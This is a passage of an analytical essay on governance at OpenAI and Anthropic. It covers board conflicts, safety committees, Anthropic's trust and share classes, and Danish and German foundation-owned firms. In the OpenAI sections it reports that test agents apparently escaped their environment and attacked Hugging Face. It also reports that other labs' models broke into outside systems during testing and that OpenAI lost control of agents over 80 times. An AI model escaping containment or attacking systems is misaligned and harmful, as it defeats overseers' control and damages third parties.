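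### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for the extra director.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Two hostile boards could paralyse a company, and directors who attend the company's meetings learn more about it. But the Foundation's main power is to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the nine people who sit on both boards would be voting on their own seats. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to join them for a majority.

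The memorandum's remedy for divided loyalties is yearly training for the company's overseers on when to put the charity first. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so the overseers are taught partly by an employee of the business they oversee.

Christiano is a strong choice for the job. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on the same problem. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI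 and all evaluations of models, so the government has lost his help in testing them.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement, describes the appointment as a late public-relations move amid anger over OpenAI's safety practices. It grades OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". That seems about right, since the memorandum called for only one extra director, who was appointed, and the attorneys general could have asked for a majority.

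Several directors also have money in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine such companies, including roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate that deal.

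According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten people on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined had commercial ties. Bret Taylor, the chairman, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, and their companies are also customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

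These ties aren't equally troubling. A bank that buys OpenAI's software wants it to be cheap and reliable, and could probably switch to a rival. Someone who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI spends more, and may gain when it overpays. An owner of a chip or power company also has a direct reason to dislike a long pause in training, even if they own no OpenAI shares. OpenAI classes every Foundation director except Altman as independent, which is true by the usual test that they aren't managers. Whether they would lose money from a slowdown would be a better test of their independence in deciding on one.

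### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The attack was the first serious test of the new arrangements, but the SSC's best-known power, to halt a model's release, didn't apply because the attack happened during testing, before release.

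The SSC's wider authority covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer testing if it had known about the problem. OpenAI had several chances to tell it. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack about a week after the attack began, once Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

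Nobody has said whether the SSC heard any of this before the attack, though OpenAI later promised that the committee would oversee the investigation. If managers told the committee in June, it shares responsibility for letting the tests continue. Otherwise, its right to approve safety decisions had little practical effect that month.

The SSC's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the charity is a "grantmaking organization". That is a strange description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety, though he was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely. A few engineers who report to Kolter and have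 access to the company's incident logs would help more than another director, and the Foundation already has the right to demand them.

*OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team just before the break-in, and that it removed safety from its mission. The claim about the mission is overstated. OpenAI did drop the word from a mission statement, but the memorandum keeps the mission in the Foundation's legal charter unchanged, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring. The loss of staff is harder to dismiss. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and two other senior figures with safety backgrounds had recently left.

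OpenAI responds that losing control of agents is an industry-wide problem and that it has been unusually open about it. It published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for disclosing incidents. It also asked California's governor for tougher rules, including independent audits. Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which supports OpenAI's claim about the industry. Its defence of its own conduct is weaker, because its agents had shown warning signs for weeks.

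### Who ordered the pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had found a "Critical" cybersecurity risk in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had committed to pause at that point in its Preparedness Framework. Some of its largest training runs stayed on hold for longer, and the biggest restarted on 28 August.

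Management made this decision. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders decide how to respond to such a finding, and the SSC oversees them, as Alex Goryachev explains in a blog post on the Astra case. OpenAI said it paused under its own policy and didn't mention an order from the committee.

The rules that OpenAI announced with the pause also rely on its own staff. Automated monitors are meant to alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test immediately, Forlini reported.

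The August pause is evidence that people with a fortune in a company will sometimes hold it back. OpenAI said the pause came at "great cost", and the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. The Next Web quoted Altman as saying, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, called the pause a positive sign.

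But managers also had selfish reasons to pause. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and wrecked OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Work on customers' products continued, so the pause cost little revenue at the time. Only a case where safety conflicted with the share price would show which one OpenAI's leaders would put first.

The SSC hasn't faced such a case in public either. Kolter testified that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority, including for the two delays it had formally requested. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that management could easily accept. A useful yearly report would give the date, length and reason for each delay.

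### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

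The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which four non-profits had used against OpenAI and its rivals four days earlier. It also relies on public nuisance law, which lets the attorney general act against something that interferes with rights a whole community shares. Neither is charity law, so Bonta could have brought the same claims against a company that had never been tied to a charity.

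Bonta had another route. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, an attorney general can intervene if the Foundation's directors keep people on the company's board who undermine the mission, or if the SSC lets a dangerous model out for commercial reasons. But he would have had to prove what the directors knew and why they acted. Under the laws he chose, he can focus on what the company told the public and what its agents did. A win under those laws would also set an example for other AI developers, almost none of which are controlled by a charity.

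The special structure that Bonta negotiated in 2025 has played little part in the biggest enforcement action against OpenAI so far. It may matter more later, since he reserved all his rights in the memorandum. Bracy wrote in July that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, they would owe $5 billion. Anything the Foundation paid would come from charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. A court order on testing would be better for the public than a large fine,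 since it could make the company safer without taking money from medical research.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI has dealt "constructively" with Bonta's office and will continue to (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

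If that is accurate, the quarterly meetings in the memorandum haven't given Bonta what he needs. An attorney general can go to court, which the SSC can't easily do against its own company, but like the committee, he depends on the company for information. He also usually acts late. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued four months after the agents broke in.

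Other states have also acted, though they have no special role in overseeing OpenAI's charity. Florida sued both bodies in June under its consumer-protection law, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of attorneys general who want answers about what happened in July. Any state can apply its consumer law to a company that does business there, but only a few have much say over a particular charity, and the two with the most say here have already agreed to OpenAI's structure. Bonta should at least have a copy of the contract that defines the SSC's approval right. He could compare it with what the committee did in June and July, and ask a court to act if the Foundation's directors neglected their duty.

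## Anthropic's trust: directors chosen by people who own no shares

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, so it gains financially when the company's value rises. Anthropic separates control from financial interest more than OpenAI does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the company's seven directors, but the trustees have no stake in the profits and the trust's single share pays nothing.

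### The 2023 design

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company turned the committee into a trust and asked lawyers and law professors to look for weaknesses in it. When Anthropic announced the trust, it called the arrangement an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others.

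The argument for the trust starts from the risk that the company will harm people who have no contract with it. Customers can refuse to pay for a model and employees can ask for better terms, but a person harmed by a model they have never used has nothing to bargain with. Public benefit status gives that person little protection, because shareholders still decide whether the directors keep their jobs. Anthropic therefore wanted "a different kind of stockholder" that would replace directors who neglected the public.

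The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as Anthropic. After a funding round in 2023, it received a new class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could elect would grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They also get advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

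Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events, and didn't expect them to get involved in everyday business or ordinary commercial strategy. It gave the example of making sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if a rival then gets to market first.

The design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained directors. Anthropic's reason was that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. That is sensible for an experiment, but it means shareholders could weaken a trust that was meant to limit their influence.

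The trust agreement also lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the trust. Members of the public have no such right, although the trust exists for their benefit. Shareholders might well sue trustees for being too strict with the company, but they have little reason to sue them for being too lenient.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. By October 2026, only Shah was still a trustee, and Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

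Three newer trustees serve with Shah. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

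The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Changing jobs is not improper, and the company presumably wanted him for his experience, but trustees who might later want a senior post at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if they own no shares. A rule making trustees wait two or three years before taking a job at the company would deal with this problem with few drawbacks.

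Charity leaders may have a similar reason to be friendly to Anthropic, because its seven co-founders have pledged to give away shares that were worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Several past and present trustees have run organisations that depend on grants and donations. Trustees who own no shares may therefore still not be "financially disinterested", though this is not evidence that any of them has gone easy on Anthropic.

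Trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms, Zinner reports. Before making an appointment, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice gives management a chance to object before the trustees decide, but not a veto.

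### The directors they elected

The table shows the board in early October 2026, as described by loops, and how the public offering in November changed the elections.

| Directors, October 2026 | Who elected them before the offering | Who fills the seats after it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Voting shareholders; the founders have 50.1% |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders | Voting shareholders; the founders have 50.1% |
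| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The LTBT | The LTBT |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in Donald Trump's first White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee.

Narasimhan joined the board on 14 April 2026, and Jay Kreps, who held the trust's fourth seat, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trust therefore had all four of its directors in place for only a few weeks. Kreps's resignation left the board evenly split between three directors from the trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

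For more than four months, the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors but had only three on the board. If those three had voted that summer to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have ended this at any time by appointing a fourth director. Zinner's chart of the final prospectus also notes an additional approval requirement for one of the trust's four seats, so the trustees can fill only three of the seven entirely as they choose.

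Critics also question whether these are the right people. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one of its directors has no visible focus on existential risk. Since Christiano's departure, none of the trustees has been a specialist in AI safety, which matters if they have to judge a technical dispute between managers and worried engineers.

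On the other hand, the head of a drug company has experience keeping a valuable product off the market until the tests are finished, and a central banker is used to making unpopular decisions. The trustees could make up for gaps in their technical knowledge by hiring a few technical staff who answer to the trust and own no Anthropic shares.

The rule against a financial stake applies to trustees, and the 2023 announcement contained no similar rule for the directors they elect. A director who owned shares would have the same interest in a profitable release as any other shareholder. The trustees could refuse to elect anyone who won't give up their shares, though this might leave fewer candidates.

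### The public offering and the five share classes

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure that would give the co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Two months later the company sold shares to the public, with a final total of 1,127 million shares worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers received Class A stock, one of five classes in the prospectus.

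| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | The only class on sale |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes | Generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors | No | One share, with no expiry date |
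| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No | One share, which ends when too few founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | Created at the offering |

OpenAI also has a Class N, but there it carries the charity's power to appoint the board.

The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The LLC votes as a majority of its seven members decide, so any four of them control its vote.

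Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in all. That is about 12.6% of the 13.3 billion shares in the earlier examples. But Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price implies roughly 18.1 billion shares, probably because it includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. Of that larger total, the founders own about 9.3% together and 1.3% each.

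Anthropic's founders have a share of the general vote four or five times as large as their share of the profits. Mark Zuckerberg's ratio at Meta is similar, but his vote elects the whole board, while the Anthropic founders' vote elects three of seven directors. The founders' stakes are unusually small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described Dario Amodei's stake, then reported as about 2%, as one of the smallest for any founder-chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

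The founders' votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. If all seven carried out their pledges, they would own less than 2% of the company on the larger count but still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away up to 98% of their shares and still have a say. This is good for the public because founders with fewer shares have less to gain from a risky release, though it conflicts with the principle that votes should follow money.

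Outside investors lost a board seat in the offering. Preferred shareholders had previously elected one director, a right Anthropic created in 2023 to give investors a voice on the board. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, now decides all three seats outside the trust's control.

The offering also made the company less dependent on the next investor. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private sale, and Mowshowitz found that it had about $131 billion beforehand. That is more than three times the payments due in the following year. Its total commitments are around $900 billion, so it can't stop earning money for long, but it could afford to hold back a model for several months if the directors wanted to.

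Finally, the offering exempted Anthropic from some stock-exchange rules. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent nominating committee. This allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee and help choose the other directors.

### Four votes under the rules

Suppose every public shareholder votes against the founders. The Class F share always has enough votes to make up 50.1% of the total, so if there are A votes from Class A shares, it has

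F = (50.1 ÷ 49.9) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

With 10 billion Class A shares, a figure chosen for the example, Class F would cast about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, Class F would gain another 1.004 billion votes. The founders' own Class A shares would bring them to about 58% of the vote in the example. They could then fill all three seats, but they couldn't use this vote to replace any of the trust's four directors.

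A split among the founders can have a very different result. When most of them can't agree, Class F copies the Class A vote. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question if all seven take part, because one side must have at least four. But one might abstain or leave. If six founders split three to three and 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, Class F also casts 60% of its votes in favour:

0.6 × 49.9% + 0.6 × 50.1% = 60%

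The proposal passes, and ordinary shareholders have in effect decided the matter. If the founders disagree about safety, the decision could therefore fall to the people whose influence the structure is supposed to limit. The founders know this, so they have a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. If only three remained, two would be a majority. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, could then decide every general vote by themselves if both were among the three.

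Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders would elect the three general seats. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, KSL reports. If the three seats fell into different groups, investors could replace only one of those directors a year. The trust would keep its majority because Class T has no expiry date, and no founder would have a special vote to counter it, so the trustees would have more power than at any time since 2023.

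The remaining case is a fight between the trustees and the people who work at the company. Suppose the trustees remove one of their directors without cause, meaning the director did nothing wrong, and the founders object. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to remove directors it elected, and that employees vote on limited matters, without saying which. Mowshowitz reads the full filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

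If such a removal went to an employee vote, the employees would decide the result, because the founders hold no Class E shares and couldn't win alone. An employee with $1 million of ordinary shares would get about $9,000 from the release in the earlier example and bear $152 of its harm. If the trustees had dismissed the director for supporting that release, the employee would have a financial reason to vote the director back in.

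Some would vote against that interest, since many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. Staff also know more about the models than the trustees do. A vote would at least let them object without threatening to leave, which was the only leverage OpenAI's staff had in November 2023. But trustees who expected Anthropic's staff to oppose them, as OpenAI's staff opposed its board, might never try to remove anyone.

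### Whether the trust can be undone

People have suspected since the trust's early days that shareholders could undo it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the company had published too little to rule this out. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, presented copies of the charter from the State of Delaware, which showed that a shareholder vote above a set threshold could change the trust's powers. The follow-up counted it slightly in Anthropic's favour that the charter contained nothing worse, but kept its main concerns.

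By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trust, because turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. Any way to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways, wasn't public either. The prospectus came out later that month, as did Mowshowitz's conclusion about the founders and employees.

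If he is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff are the people best placed to overrule the trustees. Outside investors are no longer the main threat to the trust, since even Amazon and Google have no general vote. Leaders and staff may care more about the company's mission than Amazon does, but they also own shares, and most have a far larger part of their wealth in Anthropic than any index-fund investor does.

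There has to be some way to overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors and have no term limits. If nobody could remove them, a foolish or corrupt group could keep control of the board indefinitely. Anthropic says in the filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't support its mission will end up holding the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but those provisions leave them a great deal of freedom.

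A better safeguard would be to let someone without shares remove the trustees, such as a court acting on a complaint from a public official. If employees and founders vote on removal, the decision rests with people who profit when the trustees are overruled.

The secrecy is harder to justify, because the trust agreement contains no model weights or customer data, which Anthropic has reasons to protect. Publishing it would let outsiders check who can change the trust, and would probably help the company if the terms are as strong as it suggests. The less the public knows about the rules, the more it has to rely on the trustees' character. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

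### What the trustees decide

The prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). That fits the 2023 plan, but it leaves the trustees without a vote on some of the questions they were appointed to consider. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps to improve itself, and the company tells investors it will lose to rivals without it. The company also says it won't slow its most advanced AI work except as part of an industry-wide effort. A trustee who disagreed could raise the objection with management or look for a director who shared it, but neither would quickly stop a particular model.

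OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, at least on paper. Anthropic's trust has the stronger power in the long run, because its trustees own no shares and only they can choose a majority of the board, while most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they oversee. Having both powers would be safer. Anthropic could require its own safety and risk committee to approve any release above a certain level of danger. The trust elected both of the committee's members, so the trustees would then have an indirect say over releases.

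So far the trustees have not publicly overruled Anthropic's management, and their visible work consists of appointing trustees and directors. The managers may have taken good advice before a disagreement became public, or they may not yet have proposed anything that a careful trustee would oppose. It is also possible that the trustees rarely challenge anybody. Zico Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI came out only because of a lawsuit, so the lack of public conflict is weak evidence for any of these explanations. A yearly statement of what advice the trustees gave, and how often management rejected it, would help to show which is correct.

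Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard critics of unelected directors, think that "mission guardians" have too much power, not too little. They compare Anthropic with OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, according to Fortune (2026), which counts these as the only three companies that have ever given such guardians the power to override investors. Ben & Jerry's got into a bitter dispute with its parent company, Unilever, and accused it of dismissing the chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism.

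Three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Ben & Jerry's political campaigns aren't much like a decision to hold back a dangerous model. Investors have also done well in some companies that gave them little say. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the extra votes in the first group usually belonged to founders with large fortunes in the stock, so the figures are little evidence of how investors would do under trustees who would lose nothing if the price fell.

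### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced another body, the Public Benefit Fund, and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Kahn reports that the fund will give money to charitable organisations and may support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it.

The fund is separate from the trust. Its shares carry no general vote, so running it gives no say over the board. The company's announcement did not say who would run the fund, according to *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an editorial from The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The choice matters because charities receiving billions of dollars in grants will be reluctant to criticise whoever controls the money. If the founders directed the fund, they would have both the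 largest vote in general elections and great influence over charities that might otherwise criticise Anthropic.

Keeping the fund away from the board does have an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, in which the charity that holds the endowment also has the votes. Anthropic's fund would lose money if delaying a model lowered the share price, but it can't vote against the delay. The trust, which has no endowment, can elect directors who favour a delay.

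The fund can pay for only a small part of the damage a bad release might cause. In the example release, its share of the profit would be one cent for every dollar of harm. It could do more for people who lose their jobs. If it paid out 5% of its $70 billion each year, it could give a million of them about $3,500 a year each. That is well short of a year's wages, and the amount would fall if Anthropic's share price did.

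## Foundation-owned companies such as Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Zeiss

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from October 2025, so neither has much of a track record. In northern Europe, foundations have controlled large companies for far longer. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, for more than 140 years, and a foundation has owned Zeiss, the German optics company, since the late nineteenth century.

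Researchers call these owners industrial or enterprise foundations. They are most common in Denmark, where Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied them since the 1990s. Companies owned by foundations can become very large. In *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2018), Thomsen estimates that they provide only 5% of Danish jobs but do half of the country's research and development and make up 70% of its stock market's value.

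### How a foundation keeps control

A founder gives shares to a foundation and writes a charter that states its purpose, which is usually both to keep the company going and to fund charitable work from its dividends. Under the Danish statute, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the gift is irrevocable and nobody outside the foundation can own its assets. The founder and close relatives can't form a majority of the board without the state's consent. The charter can favour the family with grants, but only relatives alive when the foundation is created and one generation after them.

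A foundation's board typically chooses its own successors. Thomsen found no difference in performance between these boards and boards with outside appointees, such as those chosen by a royal academy. If anything, the self-perpetuating boards did slightly better financially. This is reassuring about the boards' competence, but it doesn't show whether they served the public.

Danish law partly separates control of the foundation from control of the company. The company's managers can't appoint members of the foundation's board, and its chief executive can't normally chair that board. But the same people can sit on both boards, and in some foundations the two boards are identical. Denmark's governance guidelines recommend that at least a third of a foundation's board be independent, according to *Justerede anbefalinger for god fondsledelse 2025*.

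Many charters also forbid the foundation to sell its controlling stake. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can't sell its high-vote shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk, and the Zeiss foundation can't sell its two companies. A hostile bidder therefore has nobody to buy control from. But the ban also ties the charity's wealth to one business, so the foundation will always have a large financial interest in the company it controls. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is free to sell its ordinary shares.

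A foundation's board answers to no shareholders, so someone else has to supervise it. In Denmark, a government agency called the Danish Business Authority does this. It can demand information, appoint investigators at the foundation's expense, reduce excessive board pay, and remove directors who have proved unfit. A foundation also needs the agency's approval to change its charter or make an extraordinary decision that might endanger the foundation's purpose, a veto that California's attorney general does not have over OpenAI's charity.

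The Danish agency checks only whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter. It can't intervene in business decisions, and Thomsen writes that it rarely replaces a board. If a foundation-owned company planned to release a dangerous AI model, the agency could ask whether the release fitted the foundation's purpose, but it would have no power to judge the safety tests. The Danish business minister's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would repeal some of the requirements on these foundations.

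### Three ways to divide votes and capital

Novo Nordisk, Bosch and Zeiss all have a foundation behind them, but they divide control rights and economic rights differently.

| Company | Who owns the capital | Who has the votes | Who chooses the people in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | The foundation has over 25%, other investors the rest | The foundation has over 70% | Mostly the foundation's existing board |
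| Bosch | A charitable foundation has about 94%, the founder's family most of the rest | A separate trust has about 93% | The trust's existing partners |
| Zeiss | The foundation has 100% | The foundation has 100% | The science ministries of two German states |

At Novo Nordisk, the foundation's special shares carry ten times as many votes as the shares that the public can buy. If a foundation owns a fraction x of the capital, all in ten-vote shares, its part of the vote is

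10x ÷ (1 + 9x)

A foundation whose shares carry ten times the votes of other shares would have about 77% of the votes with a quarter of the capital. This lets a company raise a lot of money from investors without giving up control, but the method is harder to use now. Thomsen notes that large investors have refused to buy into new Danish share issues with unequal votes. American investors have been more willing to buy, as Anthropic's share sale showed.

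Bosch, the German maker of car parts and household appliances, separates votes from money almost completely. Its charitable foundation collects dividends but has no vote, and the votes belong to a trust that has no claim on dividends. This is the closest precedent for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). But the partners in Bosch's trust include present and former leaders of the company, so they may well share management's view of what is good for Bosch, even though they don't gain as shareholders do.

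Zeiss's parent company has one shareholder, a foundation that the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889. Outsiders own parts of some Zeiss subsidiaries. The foundation also owns the glassmaker Schott. According to *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025), it uses the proceeds to meet the business's need for capital, share surplus with employees, and support research and community projects. Because state ministries head the foundation, voters have an indirect influence over it, which they lack at Bosch and Novo Nordisk.

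### What the research found

The most detailed evidence on how foundation-owned companies behave comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 other Danish firms from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned firms were much larger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, industry and profitability. They also made separate comparisons with large firms and with family firms.

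| Foundation-owned firms, after adjustment | Against all other firms | Against large firms | Against family firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of assets financed by owners' money, not debt | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Managers leaving in a year | 0.07 fewer | 0.08 fewer | 0.03 fewer, weak evidence |
| Odds of closing or disappearing in a merger in a year | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
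| Investment score, from 0 to 1 | 0.016 higher | 0.028 lower | No clear difference |

The foundation-owned firms borrowed less than other firms, kept their managers longer and were less likely to disappear. The difference in debt is substantial, given that the average firm in the sample financed about 42% of its assets with owners' money. The results are weaker in comparison with family firms, whose owners also plan to stay. Large foundation-owned firms also scored lower on investment than other large firms, which doesn't fit the idea that patient owners invest more.

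These owners aren't indulgent, either. After a loss-making year, the difference in managers' departures disappeared, and more managers left foundation-owned firms than family firms. A foundation's board may find it easier to dismiss a manager than a family does to dismiss a relative.

Foundation-owned firms tend to survive longer than other firms. Thomsen and colleagues compared firms that were still alive at 30 and found that 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by the age of 60, against 80% of the others. They consider this fairer than comparing all firms, of which about 30% of the foundation-owned ones and 10% of the others lasted beyond 40 years. Much of that gap arises because founders often hand over their shares some 30 years after starting the business, so a company that goes bankrupt after ten years is counted among the other firms even if it would later have become foundation-owned.

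Even this doesn't prove that the foundations kept their companies alive, because a founder with a solid, cautious business may be more likely to set up a foundation than one whose business needs a rescue. Thomsen and colleagues accept that this could partly explain the result, and they don't recommend forcing foundation ownership on anyone.

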